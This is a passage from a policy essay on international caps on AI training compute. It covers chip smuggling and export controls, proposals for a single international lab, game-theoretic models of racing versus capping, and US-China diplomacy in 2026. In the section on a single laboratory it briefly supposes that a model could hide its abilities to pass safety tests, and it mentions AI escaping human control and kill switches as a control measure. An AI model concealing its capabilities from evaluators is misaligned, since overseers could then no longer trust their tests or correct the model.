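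Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. Five days later, prosecutors charged a Chinese executive with helping Megaspeed smuggle them. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) describes allegations that the executive paid for servers and used his own companies as a front. No court has ruled on these claims, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

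Remote access is another gap, besides smuggling. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, complained about reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. Only the data centre's operator could say who was using them.

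China's own chip production is a further weakness. Huawei designs AI chips, and Chinese plants can make them, though on older equipment and not as well as TSMC does. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei also obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If that is true, TSMC didn't always know whose chips it was making. It also suggests that Chinese plants couldn't meet Huawei's needs, which is some evidence that the concentrated supply chain gives governments leverage. Ansari warns that this leverage will shrink if other countries learn to make advanced chips.

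Outsiders can't easily measure how well the controls have worked because they don't know how much computing power China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total from demand for AI services and attributes about 32% of it to uses such as surveillance and recommendation systems, which are the hardest to quantify.

Ansari cites one assessment of the export controls as "mostly successful" at slowing the spread of leading chips. That seems fair, but slowing China down is easier than keeping every large cluster under a cap. A treaty would have some advantages over the controls, because inspectors would have a legal right to open the boxes, record each chip at the factory and work inside China, whereas American officials now have to stop a trade that buyers in China want to continue. The smuggling cases mostly show what happens when officials lose track of chips after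 the first sale, so they aren't evidence that a system designed to follow the chips would fail.

### When a state openly refuses

Verification can expose secret violations, but it can't stop a government that expels the inspectors and starts training openly. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis when inspectors detect a violation. Scher and colleagues also cover the responses, which range from sanctions to military strikes. Whether the milder responses have time to work depends mainly on how many chips the country already has.

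A country with 1,000 H100s would need 79 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If the chip-making countries refused to sell it more chips, it could do little except wait for better methods, and sanctions would have years to take effect. It could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so export limits and sanctions couldn't protect the lower cap in the same way, but a model trained with that much compute should be less dangerous.

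If China gathered the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributes to it, and they were all as fast as H100s, it could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 26 days. The run would take longer in practice because the chips are of many kinds and spread over many sites. But sanctions usually take years to change a government's policy, if they do at all. The United States could reach 10²⁷ FLOP at least as quickly as China.

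Reducing the number of chips is one way to gain time. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to keep the chips in use under inspection, both to preserve the benefits of existing AI and because they thought governments would be more likely to agree. That choice leaves much less warning if an agreement breaks down.

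AI Frontiers makes a more optimistic case for deterrence, arguing that the chip supply chain is so fragile that either the United States or China could hold the other back through export controls or sabotage of key suppliers, and that either could disrupt the other's training runs with cyberattacks. But export controls would do little about chips already in the country and might not affect a training run that took only a few months. The remaining options are sabotage and military strikes, which could start a nuclear war between the two countries.

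## Would a single international laboratory be safer?

Governments that enforced a compute cap would still have to decide whether anyone should work above it. The MAGIC proposal would allow one international laboratory to do so, while MIRI would allow nobody to until its proposed halt ended. Other proposals would set a limit for the laboratory itself, or assign inspection and development to separate bodies.

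### Why one builder might be better than five

The main argument for one laboratory is that it ends the race. A company that expects a rival to release a powerful model soon has a reason to cut its own testing short. Even if nobody were racing, the most optimistic developer would in effect decide for everyone. Suppose that five developers consider building a model that is in fact too dangerous, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them builds it is

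1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

With a single laboratory the chance is 10%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It is milder when developers rely on the same tests, because they then tend to make the same mistakes.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a similar merger among Western developers and warns that it might reduce racing less than people expect. Teams inside one project can compete, and governments can slow a race between companies by regulating them.

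One site should be easier to protect than several. The research organisation RAND grades AI developers' security from level 1 to level 5. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that no company had reached level 3, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. An international laboratory could concentrate money and guards on reaching level 5, though employing people from many rival countries would make spying easier.

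Supporters also expect that MAGIC would share its discoveries with all member governments and answer to them, rather than to private owners as a company does. Miotti promises "democratic oversight", but many member governments would not be democracies, and voters have less influence over a treaty body than over a national regulator.

### Unsafe for everyone, or only for companies?

The case for a cap rests on the claim that nobody knows how to build very capable AI safely. A reader of the 2023 draft treaty argued that, if so, exempting one laboratory makes no sense wherever governments set the cap:

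- If the cap is so low that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for important projects of their own.
- If the cap is high enough that exceeding it might be dangerous, it is dangerous for MAGIC too.

An AI system that escapes human control does the same damage whether a company, an army or an international body built it. Exempting one international laboratory also makes the cap harder to defend in public. People may accept that a technology is too dangerous for anyone to build, but they are less likely to accept this if an official laboratory is allowed to build it.

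Supporters can reply that the builder does matter, because a laboratory with no rivals can stop without falling behind. Hausenloy and colleagues would have MAGIC halt development and wait for new evidence whenever it couldn't prove a model safe. A company that did this might lose its customers. So a patient, isolated laboratory might safely study some models that a hurried company could not.

That is a fair answer to part of the dilemma, but MAGIC can stop when evidence is lacking only if it recognises the gap. A model that hides its abilities could pass MAGIC's tests as easily as a company's. Without competitors, researchers would have time to improve the tests, but they would still need a way to know when the tests were good enough. Governments that had funded MAGIC in the hope of medical breakthroughs and economic growth might also press it to move faster if they tired of waiting or suspected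 that another country was training a model in secret. That suspicion would become more reasonable as better methods made secret training easier, so MAGIC would be free of rivals only as long as inspectors could enforce the cap.

How much the dilemma matters depends on where the cap is set. Developers have already trained models with up to about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP without a catastrophe, so a laboratory exempt from a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could do a lot of research on familiar models, although these are also the models that countries would most want to build themselves. A laboratory exempt from a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be working with unfamiliar models from its first large training run.

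The obvious fix is to limit the exempt laboratory too, as Tolga Bilge's 2023 treaty does. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the treaty would let only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The upper limit is about a fifth higher than GPT-4's training compute. It would need regular cuts, because if training methods became three times as efficient each year, that much compute would be enough to match GPT-6 Astra after about 3.3 years.

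Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, would instead set the limits by risk. Their plan, published by a Canadian think tank, has four tiers:

| Assessed risk to global safety | Who may build |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Anyone, with no common global restrictions |
| Manageable | Licensed developers |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory |
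| Unacceptable | Nobody, until better safety methods exist |

The joint laboratory would also need permission from a political council, which would act on the advice of a separate agency. This answers the dilemma in principle, since the third tier contains the models that are safe enough for a careful laboratory to build but not for competing companies. But assigning models to tiers requires estimating their risk, and where scientists disagree, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. Experts now disagree so widely that this rule could put almost every new frontier model in the top tier and leave the laboratory with little it could legally build.

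### One target and one source of power

If MAGIC alone had frontier models, thieves would have fewer targets, but a successful theft would do more harm. The thief would have the most capable model in the world, and no law-abiding country or company outside MAGIC would have a comparable one to defend itself with.

A single laboratory could also weaken safety research. If each group of researchers has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw in a model, the chance that nobody finds it is 70% with one group and 0.7⁵, or about 17%, with five independent groups. In the earlier calculation, by contrast, five developers were more dangerous than one. It is therefore better to have few developers and many independent groups checking their models. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* similarly argues that competition gives developers a reason to scrutinise each other's systems.

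A single laboratory could keep some of that independence. At CERN, for example, two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, run separate detectors on the same accelerator. Both found the Higgs boson in 2012, which made each result more convincing. MAGIC could set up rival safety teams in the same way, but they would share a director, a budget and probably many assumptions. Outside checkers would be better, but MAGIC's secrecy would keep most of them out. Chatham House suggests a different "CERN for AI" that would arrange for researchers to test companies' models.

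Concentration of power is harder to fix. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build human-level AI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved quickly enough. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, also from Forethought, tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would be bad for this reason, but stresses that the overall effect is very unclear. Even *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of centralization, accepts that a single project may be the best option, because separate developers could find it harder to maintain high safety standards.

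International membership should help, since each government has a reason to stop the others from taking over. But council votes would do little to stop a country that can seize the laboratory by force. A small host such as Singapore would be less able than the United States or China to dominate the project, but also less able to protect it from them.

### Who would oversee MAGIC?

The 2023 papers don't specify voting rules or name an outside body that could overrule MAGIC, even though MAGIC would both set the cap and be exempt from it. A council of governments could have that power, but it would need its own technical staff to avoid relying on MAGIC's account of its own models.

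The laboratory's scientists might be the first to notice a problem, but MAGIC's secrecy rules would make it risky for them to speak up about it. Miotti's draft treaty protects whistleblowers who report dangerous work to the country where it takes place or to a trusted international agency. If MAGIC were that agency, scientists would be protected only when reporting to the host government or to the laboratory itself.

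The papers also don't explain how members would dissolve MAGIC. The draft treaty lets countries withdraw, but it doesn't settle who would keep an international laboratory's models and chips after a break-up. A departing country could also bring home scientists who knew how to build the world's most capable AI. If MAGIC had done its job well, the race that followed its collapse would start with much more advanced AI than the race it was meant to prevent.

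### Forethought's coalition of democracies

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is much more specific about who would be in charge. It models the project on Intelsat, the consortium that governments formed in 1964 to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea). China could join later.

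Forethought's project would hire existing companies to build human-level AI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. MAGIC, by contrast, would start by trying to make GPT-4-level models safe. Forethought accepts that its plan would bring human-level AI sooner, in exchange for a lead large enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments. If China stayed outside the project and kept up, the project would have sped up the race without gaining that lead.

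Votes would depend on investment. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that obeyed the rules another 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The United States could block these decisions, as could any four other founders.

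The fuller treaty text in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a weaker version of this check. Major decisions require two-thirds of the votes but not the founders' separate approval. Companies and individuals could buy shares without getting votes. If they bought the whole 23%, and only the other shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision by itself. Starting a training run is also not on the list of major decisions, although the safety policy that governs such runs would be set by a two-thirds vote.

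Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, partly because the median leader of a democracy is less likely to want dictatorship than one picked at random. This argument works only if the median leader has the deciding vote. The American government would have 52% of the votes, so it would decide ordinary matters whoever was president.

The plan therefore adds physical checks. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The model's parameters would stay encrypted until two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them, possibly using Shamir's secret sharing. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member receives one other point on the line. One point gives no information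 about the key, but any two members can combine their points to draw the line and find it. To require six members, the designers would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

This kind of encryption protects stored copies better than running ones. Once the founders had unlocked a model, the country hosting the machines might be able to seize it, and the other members would have to rely on the kill switches. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse to accept the switches. The author has also become more hesitant about the idea since first writing about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

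### Separating the builder from the inspector

Belfield would divide the work among four institutions. National regulators would assess large training runs and might eventually have to approve them. An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would build frontier models in a partnership with companies, starting with a pilot project and gradually absorbing the others.

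This design avoids MAGIC's worst conflict of interest, because a separate agency would judge the builder. But the builder would belong to one bloc, so other countries would depend on American and allied models while accepting limits on their own. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and accepts that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if it didn't.

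Countries that fear such dependence could build a joint laboratory without giving it a monopoly. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries other than the United States and China pool their chips, data and researchers. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from such countries or work in them. Europe plans five sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If those chips matched the H100, one site could complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about nine months. The plan would spread power more widely, but it would also add a competitor. In the earlier example, adding a sixth independent developer would raise from 41% to 47% the chance that someone built the dangerous model. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes addressing that rivalry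 by having the United States and China back one laboratory together.

An international body could also oversee AI without building it. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes one that would bring national safety authorities together, ensure that each country adopted basic rules, and eventually help verify compliance. Countries that fell short could lose access to markets. *Article III* of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes a stricter inspectorate. An inspectorate could still abuse its access to companies' secrets, but it would have no superhuman AI of its own to use to seize power. It would also produce no medicines or other benefits to attract members.

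| Design | Members | Monopoly above its threshold? | Main check on the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Open to all countries | Yes | None specified |
| Joint AI Safety Laboratory | Treaty members | Yes, from 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Total ban above the upper limit |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A core group, later all countries | Yes, for "tolerable" risks | Separate council and agency |
| Forethought | Nine founders, others invited | Yes, for human-level AI | Votes, kill switches and split keys |
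| Belfield | US and allies build; a wider group accepts inspection | Not by law, but chip controls limit rivals | Separate international agency |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Countries other than the US and China | No | Joint control by members |
| Inspectorate | Treaty members | Builds nothing | Not needed |

### CERN, the IAEA and the Baruch Plan

CERN is a good precedent for pooling money and scientists. European governments founded it in 1954, and each member has one vote in its council, however much it contributes. But sharing a laboratory is much easier for CERN's members because its discoveries give none of them a military advantage. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results, whereas MAGIC would keep its most important results secret.

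Hausenloy and colleagues also cite ITER, a fusion experiment that 35 nations are building in France. It is many years behind schedule, partly because members make different components at home and ship them to the site. Similar delays might do little harm at an AI laboratory that was meant to work slowly, as long as nobody outside it was working faster.

The example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, supports the idea of an inspectorate. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, but it doesn't build power stations or bombs. Its inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s because they visited only declared sites, and many countries later agreed to give them wider access. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers can still choose which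 civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI inspectorate would need the most access in the United States and China, two of those five states.

The closest precedent for MAGIC is the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have owned or managed all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and licensed the rest. It would have had the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, because the plan's designers thought only the best-informed body could tell dangerous work from safe work. The same reasoning supports exempting an international AI laboratory from the cap, since a regulator with no experience of frontier models may not know where to set it.

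*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaign proposal that takes the Baruch Plan as its main inspiration, is generous in saying the plan nearly succeeded. The UN's atomic energy commission approved it in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto over punishments for violators. The Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

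## Would rival states agree to a cap and keep to it?

A global cap on AI would face the same difficulty as the Baruch Plan, because neither the United States nor China would want to give something up first. Each would have to believe the other would obey the cap.

### Cap or race

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to cap AI or race. If both cap, each scores 0. If only one races, it gains an advantage W and the other loses W. If both race, neither expects to gain an advantage over the other. Racing also creates a chance that someone builds an AI nobody can control, which would lower each state's score by H. Say that chance is 10% if one state races and 15% if both do, because competitors take less care over safety. With W = 4 and H = 20, the scores are as follows, with A's first.

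| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −6 | −3, −3 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It scores 2 instead of 0 if B caps, and −3 instead of −6 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and score −3, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both capped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues think that company leaders who fear AI face a similar dilemma, and note that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part in the race because others would build superintelligence without him.

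The result depends heavily on what the states believe about W and H.

| Belief | W | H | Racing alone | Capping alone | Both race | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 4 | 20 | 2 | −6 | −3 | Both race |
| Winning is decisive | 10 | 20 | 8 | −12 | −3 | Both race |
| Winning matters little | 1.5 | 20 | −0.5 | −3.5 | −3 | Both cap, if each trusts the other |
| Uncontrolled AI is worse | 4 | 60 | −2 | −10 | −9 | Both cap, if each trusts the other |
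| Uncontrolled AI is far worse | 4 | 100 | −6 | −14 | −15 | Each caps whatever the other does |

It also matters whether cheating would be seen. Suppose A secretly breaks a mutual cap in the starting example, and B has a probability s of noticing in time to join the race. A can expect

2(1 − s) − 3s = 2 − 5s,

so cheating stops paying once s is above 40%. If winning is decisive, s has to be above 73%. Inspectors who discover a violation only after the cheater has won don't deter anyone.

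Two people can accept all of this and still disagree about a cap because they assign different values to W and H. Roll Call reports that President Trump believes "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and he has called the existential threat a "hoax". If W is large and H is small, racing is the sensible choice. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, which makes H enormous. But they don't recommend that the United States stop alone, because a country that adopts a cap is still exposed to whatever its rival builds.

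Both governments therefore need to be convinced. If A believes the last row and B believes the first, A will cap and B will race. Evidence that persuades both governments of the danger could do more for a cap than better treaty drafting, because it changes what each wants.

### If only the United States capped

The United States is ahead, although the table treats the two states as equals. According to Roll Call, Representative Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is serious. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in "around six months". They think that even if both countries paused, the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

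Epoch AI reached a similar figure in January 2026, finding that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Both estimates are based on models the public can test, so the gap between the companies' internal models could be quite different.

The gap in computing capacity is much wider. China has 1.12 million frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count, only about 5.5% of the world total. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" and had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under licence, while it tries to develop its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy, but the chip count also suggests that China is far behind.

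A country can be far behind in chips but only months behind in models, because a single training run uses a small share of its chips. GPT-6 Astra was trained on about 100,000 chips, roughly a tenth of the number attributed to China. A chip shortage has more effect on how many experiments researchers can run and how many customers a company can serve. It would matter more if AI systems did most of the research, because they need chips too.

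Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less worth stealing. This argument is more convincing about what happens after China catches up than about how soon it catches up. If American progress stopped tomorrow, China could still copy the existing models and close most of the gap at its usual speed. To go further, it would have to make its own discoveries.

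For illustration, suppose that half of China's progress comes from copying the United States, which pauses alone for two years. China draws level after six months, then advances at half its old speed for the remaining 18. It still takes the lead, but by the equivalent of nine months' progress at its old speed, instead of the 18 months it would have gained if none of its progress depended on copying. Nobody has a good estimate of the share that comes from copying.

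A slowdown is easier to defend than a stop. If an American company had 2 million H100-equivalents, a 15% cap on capabilities compute would leave it 300,000 for capabilities work, more than a quarter of the chips attributed to China. But Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap to delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which is longer than either estimate of the lead. A short pause that ends if China doesn't match it, like the one Aguirre proposes, would risk less.

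### Where governments stood in late 2026

No major AI power was offering a cap. In his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "the responsible pacing of AI". His call was supported by a new UN scientific report, which warned of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, had also urged binding safety measures, but the United States and China both abstained.

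Xi Jinping arrived in Washington the next day for a state visit. He and Trump agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the working groups could stop problems from escalating.

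The two governments use different names for the dialogue. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Despite the American name, the talks concern AI in general, and nobody has announced negotiations on banning superintelligence.

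Bessent expected the November session to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) points out that, as of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. The channel could still help a later agreement if it gives both governments the same evidence of danger. It can't do much to expose cheating, because it relies on each country to report its own incidents.

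Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The agreement limits how armies use AI but doesn't stop companies from building more capable models. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened chip controls again, including on overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to strain relations.

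China is publicly more open to international rules than the United States. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders the same day that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation", though he accepted that AI had "some bad elements" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)).

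But China hasn't proposed a cap either. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative endorsed human control and every country's equal right to develop AI. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, emphasizing sharing the technology with poorer countries. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to adopt AI more widely. These proposals would give China more influence over the rules without requiring it to stop training larger models. They don't show whether it would accept a cap if the United States offered one.

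Britain hopes to act as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. It will chair the G20 in 2027, and Burnham, the prime minister, wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
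- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails is a cap, and a government could claim to meet most of them with rules like California's. The first, human control, is the difficult one. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)). A strict reading of this guardrail would therefore forbid developers to build more powerful systems until they had better safety methods. Governments that want to sign without slowing down will prefer a looser reading.

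The institute is due to publish draft standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek this international agreement before passing its own AI law.

### Company leaders and the public

Some leaders of AI companies say they want AI development to slow down. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought the fears were overblown. Altman and Amodei were on the programme of a UN Security Council session on 23 September. Barrett (2026) covered technology chiefs' appeals for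 the UN to act in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

These appeals fit the payoff table, since a company that would lose by slowing down alone may sincerely want a rule that slows everyone. But a company risks little by supporting a slowdown before a government drafts a rule. Whether companies back specific limits and inspections will be a better test of their sincerity.

Polls suggest that voters would accept slower progress, though their answers depend on the wording. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. In a survey the same year by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits, 64% of respondents thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable,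 or should never build it.

Neither question mentioned China. Someone who prefers safety rules to speed might answer differently if told that a rival would not slow down, or that the rules would require Chinese inspectors in American data centres. The results show that a president could probably defend an agreement that both countries kept, but they are much weaker evidence of support for a cap that only one country obeyed.

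### Battleships and biological weapons

Rival states have capped weapons before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited the total tonnage of their battleships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000. The United States could have outbuilt the others, but they all wanted to save money. Large-scale cheating was also impractical, because a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign diplomats could watch.

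The Washington Naval Treaty held for over a decade, but it had loopholes. It limited the size and guns of cruisers but not their number, so navies competed to build more of them until another treaty capped them in 1930. Japan resented its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

A compute cap has a similar loophole, since developers who can't use more compute will look for better methods. Large clusters of AI chips, like battleships, are expensive and hard to hide, but anyone with a trained model's parameters can copy it in hours. The naval powers also gave up ships that earned nothing, whereas a cap would restrict one of the most profitable industries in the world. Any fixed ratio between America and China would raise Japan's complaint again, because the country with the smaller share would be agreeing to stay behind.

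Biological weapons show how a state can break a ban when nobody can check compliance. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union. Germ weapons were unreliable and the United States had nuclear ones, so in the table's terms W was small. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments got clear evidence only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

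That mistake was not disastrous for the United States because the Soviet programme never produced a decisive advantage. A government that believes superintelligence would be decisive can't accept the same risk from a secret training programme. It would want inspections from the first day and would need to find a violation within months.

### Bringing in the others, and keeping the two leaders

To be persuaded to join the agreement, a state has to gain more by joining than by racing. In the starting example, racing alone is worth 2, so the benefits a state would lose by staying out and the penalties it would face must together be worth more than 2. Most countries have a much smaller W because they have little chance of winning, so smaller benefits and penalties should be enough to persuade them.

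Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. It could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on states that still didn't join. The access would have to be remote, because states that held the infrastructure themselves could use it to break the coalition's rules. Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, which MAGIC's supporters cite as proof that states can cooperate. The protocol combined incentives with penalties. A fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals, and members restricted trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty.

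Neither tool works as well on the United States or China. Sanctions on either would also hurt the countries imposing them. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls if China accepted inspections. That might have been a strong inducement a few years ago, but China's small orders for H200 chips suggest it now cares more about making its own. The offer would also leave China with more computing power if the agreement collapsed.

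Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". An American president would want something in return, and the main thing China could offer is a verified halt to its frontier development. A president who fears superintelligence from any source would value that highly, and much more than one who thinks the United States is winning.
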